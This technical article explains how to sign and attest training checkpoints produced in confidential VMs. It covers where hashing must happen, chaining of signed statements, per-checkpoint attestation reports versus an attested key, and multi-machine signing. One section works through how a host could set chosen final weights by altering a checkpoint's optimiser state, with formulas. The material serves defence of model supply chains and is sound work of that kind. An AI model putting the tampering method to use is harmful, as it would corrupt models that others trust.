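A confidential VM protects its memory but not the disks it writes to. During a save, the training program copies each GPU's state into the VM's private memory, converts it to a file format and writes the file through a device that the host controls. The signer could hash the data before the write, or read the files back and hash them afterwards.

Model signing tools usually read the model's files back from storage. The main function in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*, for example, takes the path of a model, hashes its files and signs the resulting manifest. In a confidential VM this would be unsafe, because the host could change some weights after the write finishes and return the altered file when the signer reads it. The signer would then sign weights that the training code never produced, even though the attacker hadn't stolen the key or broken into the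 VM.

If the signer hashes the data in private memory first, the same attack produces a file that doesn't match its signature, so the verifier rejects it. The host can destroy a checkpoint either way.

The signer has to hash the data in private memory. A confidential VM usually passes data to the host's devices through buffers that the host can read and write. If the signer hashes the data in such a buffer, the host can alter it just before the hash. If the signer reads files back from disk, encryption with an integrity check for each block prevents some tampering but typically not all of it, since the host can return an older block that was valid when the VM wrote it.

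Reading files back is still useful for finding damage. The signer can compare a stored file's digest with the one it computed in memory and save the file again if they differ, but it should never sign a digest that it got only from storage.

A developer could use the OMS library unchanged by saving the checkpoint to a file system held only in the VM's private memory, signing it there and then copying it to storage. Each machine would need about 44 GB of spare memory, which is a small amount for a server with eight GPUs.

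The same reasoning applies over a longer period. The Coalition for Secure AI advises signing a model as soon as possible after it is created, because a malicious insider could change it between the end of training and publication. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue just before publishing them, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature shows what NVIDIA released, but not that the training job produced it.

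A verifier has a similar gap if it hashes the files and then reopens them to load the model, because someone who controls the storage can switch them in between. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying just before loading. Loading the data into memory and then hashing and using that same copy is safer still.

### Saves that overlap with training

Large jobs often save checkpoints asynchronously. The program copies the training state to ordinary memory, then writes the copy in the background while the GPUs keep working. With this method, the hash can fail to match the file in two ways.

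The signer should hash only the frozen copy of the weights, because the live weights can change during hashing. Suppose one core on each machine takes 22 seconds to hash the live state and a training step takes 10 seconds. The end of the hash would then cover weights from two steps later than the start, so the digest would match no state that ever existed.

The program might also reuse the memory that holds the copy. If the next save begins before the current one finishes, new data can overwrite the buffer after the program computes the hash but before it writes the file. The file then contains a mixture of two checkpoints, and its signature fails verification. This doesn't harm security, but the developer loses a checkpoint and may not notice until somebody tries to use it.

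A careful signer handles one chunk at a time:

1. It copies the chunk to memory that the training program can't write to.
2. It hashes that copy.
3. It passes the same copy to the storage software.
4. After the last chunk, it computes the root and waits for storage to confirm that every file is complete.
5. It signs the root and writes the signature last.

If the signer writes the signature last, a crash halfway through leaves the directory without one, so a directory with a signature held a complete checkpoint when the signer finished.

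### Whether to sign the optimiser state

The checkpoint root should include the optimiser state, because a job that resumes from a false optimiser state can end up with whatever weights an attacker wants. Leaving it out would save 80% of the hashing, since it accounts for 560 GB of the 700 GB, and nobody who downloads the finished model needs it.

In the Adam optimiser, which most large models use in some form, the two running averages for each weight θ are m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Leaving out minor corrections, each step with gradient g and learning rate η computes

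m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g
v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²
θ ← θ − η·m/√v

A host can control the weights a resumed job reaches by altering only the optimiser state in a stored checkpoint. It sets every v to a huge number V and each m to a value M of its choice, which makes the real gradients too small to matter. Over the next few dozen steps, each weight moves by a total of about 9·η·M/√V, since 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. To reach a chosen weight θ*, the attacker sets M = (θ − θ*)·√V/(9η). Limits on gradient size don't prevent this, because they apply to new gradients and not to the stored average. If the signature covered only the weights, the resumed job would not detect the change. *OVIG* publishes roots for optimiser states as well as for model checkpoints.

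The two parts should have separate trees, so that people who have only the weights can still check them. If w is the root for the weights, o the root for the optimiser state and s the digest of everything else the job needs to resume (the step number, the random number generators and the position in the dataset), the checkpoint root is

c = H(0x02 || w || o || s)

The new prefix keeps c distinct from the nodes of either tree. A downloader computes w from the 140 GB of weights, takes the 32-byte values o and s from the developer, and checks that the three hash to the signed c.

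### From the sharded checkpoint to the released model

Developers rarely publish the same files that the job saved. They normally leave out the optimiser state, join the slices of each tensor and divide the result into files of a convenient size. Red Hat reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends files of about 20 GB and allows at most 50 GB, so the example model would become about seven files. None of their digests would match those of the original 128 files.

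A tree over tensor blocks makes the link automatic, because the seven files contain the same tensors and give the same w. This works only if the conversion keeps the names, shapes and number types. Many conversions rename tensors or merge several into one, and the verifier then has to undo those changes before hashing.

The conversion can also run in a confidential VM with its own attested key. The conversion program loads the sharded checkpoint, checks it against the signed root c, writes the release files and signs a statement that contains both c and the root of the new manifest. This handles any conversion, and the manifest can also include the configuration file and tokenizer, which the tensor tree leaves out. However, somebody has to review the code of this additional program. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a new signature for every derived model, such as a fine-tuned one, and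 describes linked signatures as the second of three maturity levels.

Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, is harder for outsiders to check because it changes every number. *PoGO* partly solves this by having miners publish a 4-bit version of the model together with the root of the 32-bit original. When a miner reveals a random 32-bit leaf, verifiers also check that it rounds to the published 4-bit values. A developer could offer the same test for a quantised release without publishing the full-precision weights. Because the test relies on sampling, it would probably miss a change to a handful of weights. It also requires a rounding rule simple enough for a verifier to repeat exactly.

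## What the key should sign: checkpoint, job configuration and order of events

A signature on the checkpoint root alone shows that the signer once computed that value. It doesn't show when, or for which job. A developer could release the checkpoint from hour 300 as the finished model, or pass off the output of a test run as that of the approved one, and the signature would still verify. The signer should therefore sign the root together with its context, in a signed statement with these fields:

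| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Purpose label and version | A signature on something else, such as a list of GPU reports, passes for a checkpoint statement |
| Run identifier | The developer mixes checkpoints from two runs that used the same key |
| Sequence number and step | A half-trained checkpoint passes for the finished model |
| Checkpoint root and the rule for computing it | The statement applies to no particular weights, or the verifier hashes them differently |
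| Digest of the previous statement | The developer drops or replaces an awkward checkpoint |
| Configuration digest | An approved program runs with settings that nobody approved |
| Container image digest | The developer swaps the training program after the VM has booted |
| Data manifest digest | An approved program trains on other data |
| Digest of the attestation report | The key has two reports, and the developer shows the one with the better TCB version |

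The container image is easy to get wrong. Training jobs often download it after boot, when the launch measurement is already final. Unlike a digest, a name such as "trainer:latest" can refer to a different image next week.

One signature has to cover all the fields. If one signature covered the root and the step, and another covered the step and the configuration, a developer could pair the root from one run with the configuration from another. *PAL\*M* avoids this by computing one authentication code over the hashes of the inputs, the operation, the verifier's challenge, the outputs and the VM's measurement. Duddu and He give each kind of attestation its own tag, and their record of a model's answer includes the earlier signed commitment to the inputs, so a reader can confirm that the computation used exactly those inputs.

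The table has no field for the time of day because a VM normally gets its clock from the host, so a signed timestamp may show only what the host claimed. A statement that includes an unpredictable public value, such as the hash of a blockchain's latest block, can't be older than that value. Publishing the statement's digest in a public log shows that the statement existed by the time the log recorded it.

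### Three moments at which to fix the configuration

The job configuration includes the learning rate, batch size, model shape and number of steps. The developer can fix these values when the VM launches, while it runs, or each time the signer signs.

To fix the job configuration at launch, the developer builds the configuration file into the initial ramdisk or puts the settings on the kernel's command line. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) illustrates why a measured identity is better than a declared one. In one boot, the experimenters modified a program but let it keep reporting its old identity, and in another they changed the boot parameters. The measurement check rejected both, and the verifier sent neither VM any keys or data. The study covered only five boots. The unmodified program passed under an experimental policy, but a strict policy rejected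 six quotes because of their TCB status.

Fixing settings at launch means that every new learning rate changes the measurement, so the verifier has to compute a new expected value for each job. The settings can't change during the run. The host can also supply a configuration digest at launch, for example in HOST_DATA, but the measured code then has to compare it with the configuration file.

Intel's runtime registers allow a later choice. Suppose RTMR3 starts as 48 zero bytes, and the VM adds a configuration digest a and then an image digest b. The register then holds

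SHA-384(SHA-384(0…0 || a) || b)

The developer publishes a and b in an event log, and the verifier repeats the calculation. The processor attests that software in the VM added exactly these values in this order, but not that a is the digest of the file that the job used. A quote shows the registers as they stood when the signer requested it, so if the signer adds the configuration digest after getting its quote, the quote contains nothing about the configuration.

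The dstack system in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* binds a signing key through RTMR3 instead of the report data. Any later quote from that VM covers the key, whatever its report data contains. AMD's reports have no runtime registers, so an SEV-SNP machine needs a vTPM to provide them, and the evidence then also depends on the vTPM's code.

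The signed statement is the most flexible place to record the job configuration. If the developer lowers the learning rate at hour 500, the configuration digest changes in the next statement and everyone can see when it happened. But the processor's attestation does not cover this digest.

| Where the configuration is fixed | What the hardware vouches for | What rests on code |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | These bytes were part of the VM's initial state | That the job used them |
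| Runtime measurement register | Software in the VM added this digest, in this order | That the digest is of the right file, and that the job used it |
| Signed statement | The signer's own code, through the launch measurement | Everything about the configuration |

On TDX, even settings on the kernel's command line rest partly on measured code, because the virtual firmware records them in the runtime registers.

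The signer should read the configuration file once into private memory, hash it, and pass the same bytes to the training program. A common mistake is to hash one copy of the file while the program reads another. Many training programs also let environment variables or command-line options override the file, so the signer should either forbid overrides or hash the final settings after the program has applied any overrides.

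Even then, an attacker who exploits a bug in the training program can change the settings in memory after the signer has hashed them. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, criticise existing attestation systems for machine learning because their evidence covers the initial state but not what happens later. They point to known vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

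Their remedy is a monitor in the VM's virtual firmware. A modified compiler routes indirect function calls and memory writes, except writes to local variables on the stack, through the monitor. The monitor keeps a flag at 1 as long as only the requested operation touches its outputs, and sets it to 0 if there is a violation. The attestation report covers the flag, the inputs and the outputs. On TDX, requests to small classifiers took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. A checkpoint statement could include such a flag, but the design is for answering requests on a CPU, and a monitor of CPU instructions wouldn't detect what a GPU writes.

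### Linking each statement to the one before

Let Sᵢ be the exact bytes of statement i. The next statement contains

pᵢ₊₁ = SHA-256(Sᵢ)

Suppose the example job briefly read an unapproved dataset around hour 300, and the developer wants to hide statement 300. If the developer deletes it, statement 301 still contains a digest that matches no remaining statement. Renumbering the later statements breaks their signatures. Swapping two statements also causes a digest mismatch.

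Sequence numbers alone would reveal a deleted statement, but not always a replaced one. If the job saved hour 300 twice after an error, the signer may have signed two different statements numbered 300, and the developer could show whichever looked better. If each statement also includes the digest of the previous one, only one of the two matches statement 301. The signer should keep the digest of its latest statement in private memory and build only on that statement. Otherwise, the developer could continue both versions from hour 300 and publish only one.

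Liu and Sharma use a similar structure for their training record. It begins with a root record and a measurement record, and each later entry includes information about the one before it. They also "ratchet" the signatures, which usually means replacing the key after each use so that someone who steals it can't sign old entries.

Links don't protect either end of the chain. At the start, the developer could load weights from a model trained elsewhere on forbidden data, run the approved job for a month and still have a perfect chain of statements. Statement 0 should therefore contain the root of the initial weights and, for a model trained from scratch, the random seed, so that a verifier can generate the same weights and compare. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for auditing fine-tuning services, addresses the same problem by requiring the provider to publish a hash of the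 base model before agreeing to any contract. All later checks in that design lead back to the base model and the client's inputs and labels.

If a developer stops publishing after hour 412, the chain ends early but has no visible gap. The signer can sign a closing statement when the job ends, but a job that crashes won't have one. Publishing each statement's digest during the run is more reliable. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific training runs, the scientist hashes the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) into a Merkle tree and records the root on a public ledger. Verifiers then re-run randomly chosen segments of the training. The random choice depends on something that doesn't exist until after the root is recorded, such as the hash of the next block, so the scientist can't prepare only the segments that verifiers will check.

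These signatures can't expose a second run that the developer never disclosed. The developer can start another 16 VMs from the approved image, which will create a new key, a new run identifier and a separate chain. The published chain doesn't change, because each link refers only to earlier statements in its own chain. The developer could train ten models this way and disclose only the one that scored best, or use the other nine for purposes that the disclosed configuration rules out. A public log doesn't help if the developer never submits the other runs to it. A verifier would need evidence from outside the chain, such as an inventory of the developer's chips and an account of what each was doing.

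### The statement for hour 412

Assume that a training step takes 10 seconds and the example job has run without interruption. At hour 412 it has completed 412 × 360 = 148,320 steps. The statement could look like this, with invented digests:

```
{
  "type": "example.org/checkpoint-statement",
  "version": 1,
  "run": "run-0042",
  "sequence": 412,
  "step": 148320,
  "root_method": "example.org/tensor-blocks-v1",
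  "checkpoint_root": "5b1f0c93e47a2d6890bc3ef17d254a86c3f9180e6ab7d4521e8f03c9b46d7a25",
  "previous_statement": "0e94b7d23c6a81f5d7280b4e95f1c36a48de720ba15c9f3762b8e04df37a1c59",
  "config": "a7d3052e81fb46c93e907ad5c264f81b0b5de793d84a1f6079c2b53e164fa80d",
  "container_image": "3fc8e16a50d79b24b82e4f0716ca93d5e9604b7f2d85f31c97ae06b84c1d52e3",
  "data_manifest": "d16e8a3529f40cb74b73e5d8a09f261c85c2d7e0f63b914a0da758f2be4c6391",
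  "attestation_reports": "94a2f7c06e1b58d3f50d3c7928e7ba4671cf0e95b3a84d2ce6590f178d32cb64"
}
```

The last field is the digest of a list of 16 attestation reports, one for each VM, with the signer's own report first. If the operator replaces a machine at hour 413, that field changes in the next statement. If nothing in the setup changes, only the sequence number, step, root and previous digest change each hour.

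The signer signs these exact bytes and stores the 64-byte signature in a separate file. Reformatting the JSON later would break both the signature and the link from statement 413. Each statement is under 1 KB, so all 720 fit in under 1 MB.

Simpler encodings can be ambiguous. The dstack system signs 11 fields joined by colons, and one field is a network endpoint. Endpoints usually contain a colon before the port number, so the format is safe only if some other rule determines where each field ends.

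### Existing formats

Three existing formats cover parts of this statement, but none records the order of checkpoints within a run in quite this way.

The closest existing system is *Atlas*, a prototype from Intel Labs (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025). It adapts C2PA, a standard for signed metadata that news organisations and camera makers use to show where a picture came from. Software in the training system hashes every input and output of an operation. When the operation ends, the software signs a record of them with a key generated in protected hardware. The record includes the hash of each input's own record, so a verifier can trace a model back to its dataset. A tamper-evident public log stores the records.

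These links run from outputs to inputs. Successive checkpoints would form a chain only if the developer treated each hour of training as a separate operation with the previous checkpoint as its input. The prototype fine-tuned two small language models on TDX, with a training overhead below 8%. Spoczynski and colleagues call their performance tests preliminary and leave training across several machines to future work.

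*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes JSON records for a model's training data, its weights, any quantised version, its deployment and each of its outputs. Each record contains the hash of the one before. The records follow the stages of a model's life, so a month of training gets a single weights record, which has a run identifier but no step number or field for the previous checkpoint.

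The larger problem is that the provider holds the root key, in a secure hardware module, and uses it to certify the keys that sign the weights. Only the deployment record has a place for a hardware quote, so a dishonest provider could sign false records about training, including the field stating that all the data is licensed. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who compromises the root key can forge the whole chain. The document is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which hasn't endorsed it, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

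TRACE, which the company OPAQUE introduced in June 2026, has more institutional support, but it records how an AI agent ran. The example in *TRACE v0.1* contains a digest of the model's weights, the VM's measurement, a hash of the policy in force, a hash of the agent's tool calls and a public key. Those fields would suit the deployment of a signed checkpoint, but the example has no field for a training step, a dataset or an earlier record. It gives the measurement as a plain value with a link to AMD's certificate server and doesn't include the attestation report, so a verifier would have to get the report elsewhere to check the processor's signature.

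The Linux Foundation (2026) took over governance of TRACE on 25 August, with AMD, Intel and Microsoft among the collaborators, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work. The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, and OPAQUE (2026) announced the same day that the number had passed 135,000. Automated systems account for many downloads of Python packages, so neither figure measures how many organisations use TRACE. The published package is still a developer preview whose format may change before version 1.0.

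| | Atlas | Sharif's draft | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Each operation on data or a model | Each stage of a model's life | An agent's run |
| Who holds the signing key | Software in protected hardware | The provider | The example includes a public key but not its holder |
| Links to earlier records | From outputs to inputs | From each stage to the one before | None in the example |
| Status | Research prototype | Individual draft, due to expire in October 2026 | Developer preview at the Linux Foundation |

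A developer who wants existing tools to read checkpoint statements can use in-toto, a general format for signed claims about files, to wrap them, and can add the provenance fields of SLSA, a framework for securing software builds. *Kettle* (2026) similarly uses in-toto for attested builds.

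## Attesting the key once or requesting a report for every checkpoint

A verifier trusts a statement because the checkpoint signing key signed it, and trusts the key because of the report that the signer requested at boot. The report data can hold the digest of anything, so the signer could instead do without the key by putting the digest of each statement there and requesting a new report for every checkpoint.

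With an attested key, the protocol is:

1. At boot, the signer creates the key pair, puts the hash of the key's record in the report data and publishes the report.
2. For each checkpoint, it computes the root, writes the statement and signs it with the private key.
3. The verifier checks the report once, then one signature per statement.

With a report for every checkpoint, it is:

1. The signer computes the root c and requests a report from each GPU, with a nonce derived from c.
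2. It writes the statement S, which includes a digest of the GPU reports and the digest of the previous statement.
3. It computes D = SHA-512(label, S), with each field's length in front, and requests a CPU report with D as the report data.
4. It publishes S with all the reports.
5. The verifier checks the reports, hashes S in the same way and compares the result with D.

If the VM requests a report for every checkpoint, the vendor attestation key signs the statement almost directly, and the VM has no signing key to keep secret for a month.

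On Intel machines, both designs depend on a key that was attested once. Intel's quoting enclave signs TDX quotes with its own software key, which Intel's software attested and whose hash is in the report data of an earlier report. But when the VM requests a quote for every checkpoint, a small enclave holds that key, outside the VM that runs the training code.

### Systems that request a report for each result

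*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs PyTorch inside an SGX enclave, without a GPU, and requests one quote per result. After training, it writes a short record containing digests of the model, its architecture, the dataset and the training configuration, and puts the record's hash in SGX's equivalent of the report data. The verifier keeps a template of the claims each approved enclave may make, so it rejects a claim about a training run from an enclave approved only for measuring accuracy.

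They trained six small models, the largest with about 15 million parameters. Each quote took 15 to 31 milliseconds. Hashing and quoting together added 0.32% to the smallest model's 11 seconds of training, and 0.01% or less to the training time of the image and text models, which took 5 to 59 hours to train.

The result was very different for single predictions. The smallest model needed less than a millisecond to load its data and make a prediction, so requesting a quote for each one added 3,955% overhead. When the enclave attested a key at startup and signed each prediction with it, the overhead fell to 117%. For one image model, it fell only from 40% to 30%, because most of the extra time was spent hashing the model, which a signing key doesn't avoid.

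*PAL\*M* extends the approach to language models on TDX with an H100 GPU. The VM requests one quote per operation, such as a training run, a fine-tuning run or an evaluation. The paper describes the report data as the operation's name, a challenge and the hashes of the inputs and outputs joined together. These values wouldn't fit in the 64-byte field, so an implementation has to hash them first.

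Training GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, took about 400 minutes, and producing the CPU and GPU evidence took about one second. Checking the dataset by hashing it took 2.3 seconds when the whole dataset was in the VM's memory, but 24 minutes, or about 5.5% of the run, when the VM read records from disk as it needed them. In that case, the VM had to hash each record on arrival because the host could alter any record between reads.

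Training reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. *PAL\*M* therefore uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime, so the order doesn't affect the product. Each record's index goes into its hash, so the product changes if the host returns record 7 when the VM asks for record 3. The method works only if the job reads every record exactly once.

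Requesting one quote at the end of an operation suits a seven-hour run better than a month-long one. If the example job requested a report only when it finished, a crash on day 29 would leave no evidence.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of binding. An enclave on Amazon's cloud creates an encryption key and attests it once, so that a model's developer can send encrypted weights and an auditor can send encrypted test code. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, which stops the test code from interfering with the measurements. It then requests a fresh attestation that covers the result and the hashes of the model, code and test data, and publishes this to a public log. Sending a secret to a VM requires a public key to encrypt it with, so a report for every result can replace a signing key but not an encryption key.

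Schnabl and colleagues' prototype tested an 8-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks. It ran without a GPU and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for a GPU outside an enclave. (The ratio of 21.7 that they highlight compares an ordinary CPU with the GPU.) They didn't measure how long attestation took, and they leave protection against replayed messages and key replacement out of the protocols they describe.

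### A direct comparison on TDX

Duddu and He ran the closest test of the two designs. Their trusted model environment lets several parties put private data into one confidential VM, where a language model answers questions about the data and other models check each answer for leaks. The VM had 32 virtual CPUs, 128 GB of memory and one H100, and ran language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for two to six parties at a time.

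They compared a TDX quote for each payload with signatures from an in-memory key that the VM had attested once:

| Task | Overhead with hardware quotes | Overhead with an attested key |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about one private document | 0.07–0.13% | 0.003–0.005% |
| Finding what several private sets have in common | 0.05–0.18% | 0.003–0.014% |
| Searching a private database | 0.02–0.03% | about 0.001% |

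For the private sets, hardware quotes took 9.2 to 10.9 milliseconds per party with two parties and 6.1 to 6.6 with six. The attested key took 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds per party, 13 to 18 times less. In another test the paper reports 7.2 to 8.5 milliseconds for the attested key, but that looks like a figure for hardware quotes, since the overhead reported with it is 0.06% to 0.13%.

The VM puts the parties' questions and answers into a Merkle tree and requests one quote for the root. Because that quote can cover a whole batch, the overhead per party fell as the group grew.

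The percentages are small partly because the rest of the work is slow. Answering a question about a document took 10.5 to 11.8 seconds even when the checking model found nothing wrong. But the percentages also weaken the case for the key. Duddu and He introduce it because they expect separate hardware reports for every party, record and answer to account for most of the overhead, yet with batching the hardware quotes always added less than 0.2%.

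### Cost in the example job

The example job has 16 machines and 128 GPUs, so attesting everything once takes 144 reports. Repeating this for all 720 checkpoints would take 103,680 reports. Only 720 of those would need to contain the checkpoint root, since one VM can request a report for the whole checkpoint. The others would confirm again which machines and GPUs were taking part.

Even the larger number of reports adds little overhead. If each GPU's evidence takes one second, as the CPU and GPU evidence together did in *PAL\*M*, a machine that attests its eight GPUs one after another needs about 8 seconds per hour. That is 0.2% of the time, even if training stops meanwhile. On AMD machines, the CPU reports take up 13.6 MB in total. If a verifier needs a millisecond to check a signature, it can check all 103,680 in under two minutes. Some setups send GPU evidence to NVIDIA's online service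 for approval, which would make training depend on that service every hour. The signer can instead collect the raw reports and leave the checking to the verifier.

Both designs require hashing, which takes longer than attestation. Duddu and He spent 58 to 65 seconds hashing model weights at startup. *PAL\*M*, on a machine with the same type of CPU, took about 27 seconds to hash the 15 GB of Llama 3.1 8B, or about 0.55 GB per second. At that speed, one core would need about 80 seconds to hash a machine's 43.75 GB share of a checkpoint, compared with 22 seconds at the 2 GB per second assumed earlier.

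An attested key's speed therefore matters little for a job that signs once an hour. It would matter if the signer signed a record of every training step, because at 10 seconds per step a month has 259,200 steps, and 144 reports for each would make about 37 million. It matters even more for a service that answers thousands of requests a second, which is closer to the use these papers address.

### What a thief can do

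A report per checkpoint leaves less to steal, which is the stronger argument for it. A thief can use a copied signing key even after the VM has shut down, and the links between statements don't prevent this. To replace checkpoint 412, the thief signs a new statement 412 and matching versions of statements 413 to 720. The original and false chains both lead back to the same genuine report, so a verifier who sees only the false one has no reason to doubt it.

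If the VM requests a report for every checkpoint, an attacker has to get a false digest into a report while the VM is running, because nobody can get a report from a VM that no longer exists. A dishonest developer could start the approved image again, but on SEV-SNP the new VM would have a different report ID.

On SEV-SNP, this design still leaves one valuable secret in the VM's memory, the communication key that encrypts report requests. A host that obtained this key could request reports with any report data, but only from that machine's Secure Processor and only while that VM existed. A TDX VM has no such key because it calls the TDX module directly.

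Requesting a report for every checkpoint also means the signer needs access to the report interface for the whole run, whereas a VM that attests the key once can close the interface after boot. If the signer runs as an ordinary process, anyone who gains control of the kernel can use the open interface. The risk is much smaller if the signer runs at VMPL0.

The published measurements are not enough to decide how much weight to give the risk of a stolen key. Duddu and He and *PAL\*M* both leave side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example) out of scope. If nothing can leak, an attested key is just as safe as a hardware report and has less overhead. Duddu and colleagues argue that leaks of the model or training data don't concern them, because their aim is integrity. That holds while the enclave requests a quote for each result. If it uses a signing key instead, as they suggest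 for predictions, anyone who obtains the key through a leak can forge results.

*PAL\*M* models its protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, and shows that a verifier accepts only quotes that the quoting enclave signed after checking the VM's local report. The proof treats the VM and its GPU as a single trusted unit and assumes that Intel's keys stay secret, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has extracted those keys.

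### Firmware changes and uncooperative hosts

A month is long enough for a chip maker to disclose a vulnerability and release a fix, and a host can install some firmware updates while its VMs keep running. A report from boot shows only the old TCB version, while hourly reports show which version was in use for each checkpoint. On AMD machines, they also include a committed version, the oldest version the host can roll back to.

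Updating to a new version doesn't secure keys that leaked earlier. If a flaw lets the host read the VM's memory until an update at hour 320, the host may already have copied the checkpoint signing key, so statements signed after the update are as doubtful as those signed before it. On an AMD machine, the host may also have copied the communication key, which remains a problem until the VM restarts. On TDX, a quote requested after the update doesn't depend on any secret that the VM held before it.

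A signer that requests a report every hour also needs the host's cooperation every hour. The host can refuse to pass on requests, and *PAL\*M* puts such denial of service out of scope. On SEV-SNP the host relays encrypted messages, so it can see that the VM is requesting a report but not which digest the report contains. On TDX the local report passes through the host in readable form on its way to the quoting enclave, so the host could identify and block the report for a particular checkpoint.

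A signer with an attested key can sign without the host's help, although the signature still has to leave the VM through a device that the host controls. This matters most when report requests fail. Linux's driver for AMD reports erases its communication key after certain failed requests, because reusing a message number would weaken the encryption. One corrupted reply can therefore stop a VM from requesting reports until it restarts, but a signer with its own key could keep signing.

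### Designs in between

**A new key for each period.** The signer can replace its key every day:

1. It creates a new key pair, using fresh output from the processor's random number generator.
2. It writes a record with the new public key, the sequence numbers that the key may sign and the digest of the last statement under the old key.
3. It requests a report for that record.
4. It erases the old private key.

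In the example job, the key for day 20 signs statements 457 to 480. A thief who copies it can't use it to sign statement 456 or 481. The thief also can't replace statement 470 once day 21 has begun, because the record for the next key contains the digest of the genuine statement 480. The randomness in step 1 has to be new. Otherwise, a thief who had copied the state of a software generator could compute the later keys. The last key has no successor, so the signer should finish with a report that covers the final statement.

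**A fresh report for the latest statement.** The signer can also keep one key and request a report once a day with

D = SHA-512(label, K, p)

where K is the public key and p is the digest of the latest statement. Because the statements are linked, this report fixes all the earlier ones too, much as a report for a Merkle root covers a whole batch. A thief can forge only statements that come after the latest report, and the next report will expose them. To connect statement 457 to the report at the end of day 20, a verifier needs the 23 statements in between, which is under 24 KB.

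A fresh report gives little evidence about whether the VM has been compromised since boot. An AMD report at hour 700 has the same launch measurement as the report at boot, even if an attacker took over the kernel at hour 500. The useful new information in a later report is the TCB version, the digest of the latest statement and the fact that the VM is still running.

An attestation report has no date. When no verifier is present to choose a nonce, *PAL\*M* derives the challenge from a timestamp, but whoever starts the operation supplies that challenge. If that is the developer, the date is only the developer's claim. For single answers from a model, *PAL\*M* suggests that verifiers publish nonces that expire, and the same method would work for checkpoints.

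The signer can show that a statement existed by a certain time by sending the statement's digest to a timestamping service, which signs the digest together with the time. Someone who steals the key in December then can't get a November timestamp for a forged statement. But the developer could get timestamps for two conflicting statements and later reveal only one.

A public log makes both visible if each entry includes the run identifier, sequence number and digest, and the verifier searches for conflicting entries. If the log contains two statements numbered 412 and one appeared a month after the run, the earlier one is probably genuine. During the run, the earlier entry isn't a safe choice, because a thief could log a false statement 500 before the job reaches hour 500, so a conflict then needs an investigation. Competitors can also follow the job's progress from its log entries.

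The table compares the designs for the example job. The daily designs need reports at the start and end of each day for 30 days.

| Design | Reports | What a thief with a copied signing key can do |
|---|---|---|
| One attested key | 144 | Replace any statement at any time |
| One attested key and a public log | 144, plus 720 log entries | Add statements, but conflicts are visible |
| A new key each day | 4,464 | Forge statements for one day until the next key's report |
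| One key, with a daily report for the latest statement | 4,464 | Forge statements made since the last report |
| A report for every checkpoint | 103,680 | Nothing, because there is no signing key |

### When to use which

Requesting a report for each result works best for short jobs that produce one thing, such as converting the final checkpoint for release, quantising it or running an evaluation, because the VM can shut down as soon as it has the report. Schnabl and colleagues use this method to link a quantised model to the original. The method also suits a developer who can't isolate a signer well enough to protect a key for a month, as long as training code can't reach the report interface.

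Attesting the key once is better when the job signs often, when reports are slow or unreliable to obtain, or when recipients use ordinary signing tools, which don't accept an attestation report in place of a signature. On Azure there is little choice, because a vTPM quote is already signed with a software key that the hardware report attests.

For the month-long example job, one key with a daily report and a log entry for every statement gives most of the protection of hourly reports, and the job can keep signing if the host fails to deliver a report. Replacing the key each day adds little work. The final checkpoint should have its own report, because it is the one most people will check. The signer should sign the closing statement, erase the private key and then request a report that covers the statement. If the measured code always follows that order, the report shows that the key no longer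 existed in the VM when the run ended, and a verifier can reject any statement with a higher sequence number.

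## Signing when training runs on many machines

The designs so far use one signer, but the example job runs in 16 confidential VMs. An attestation report describes only the VM that requested it, and each VM has only its own share of the checkpoint in private memory. The job must therefore define which machines sign and what a signature means when no machine has held the whole checkpoint.

Under any rule, each machine hashes its own share and sends the result to a machine that computes the checkpoint root. If the root comes from a manifest, each machine sends a 32-byte digest of its share. If the root comes from a tree over tensor blocks, each machine sends the hashes of all its blocks, because several machines can hold blocks of the same tensor. With 1 MB blocks, these hashes total about 1.4 MB per machine.

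### One lead machine

The simplest arrangement makes one VM the lead, which checks the others' reports and signs alone:

1. At boot, each VM creates a key pair and gets a report that binds the public half.
2. The lead collects the other 15 reports and checks their signatures, launch measurements, TCB versions and VMPL numbers.
3. The lead sends each VM a random challenge, and the VM signs it with its new key. A correct reply shows that the key's holder is online now, so the lead doesn't need a newer report.
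4. At each checkpoint, every VM sends the lead a signed message containing the run identifier, the step and the hash of its share.
5. The lead checks that all the messages are for the same step, computes the root and signs the statement.

In step 2, the lead needs an expected launch measurement to check the other VMs against. If all 16 VMs start from the same image, the image can't contain that value, because adding it would change the measurement. The lead can instead request a report on itself and require the other VMs' measurements to match its own. If it read the expected measurement from a settings file, a dishonest developer could add a VM running any code.

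The verifier needs only the lead's 1,184-byte CPU report, which takes three signature checks (two certificates and the report itself), and one 64-byte signature per checkpoint. But the verifier depends on the lead's checks of the other machines. If AMD discloses a firmware flaw in the third week, the lead's report doesn't show which of the other machines had it. The developer should archive the other 15 reports, which take up less than 18 KB, so that verifiers can repeat the lead's checks.

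An attacker who compromises the lead machine can sign anything. One who compromises any other machine can send a false hash for that machine's share, and so replace a sixteenth of the checkpoint, including the weights for about 4.4 billion parameters. If the lead becomes unavailable, nobody can sign until the job switches to a new one.

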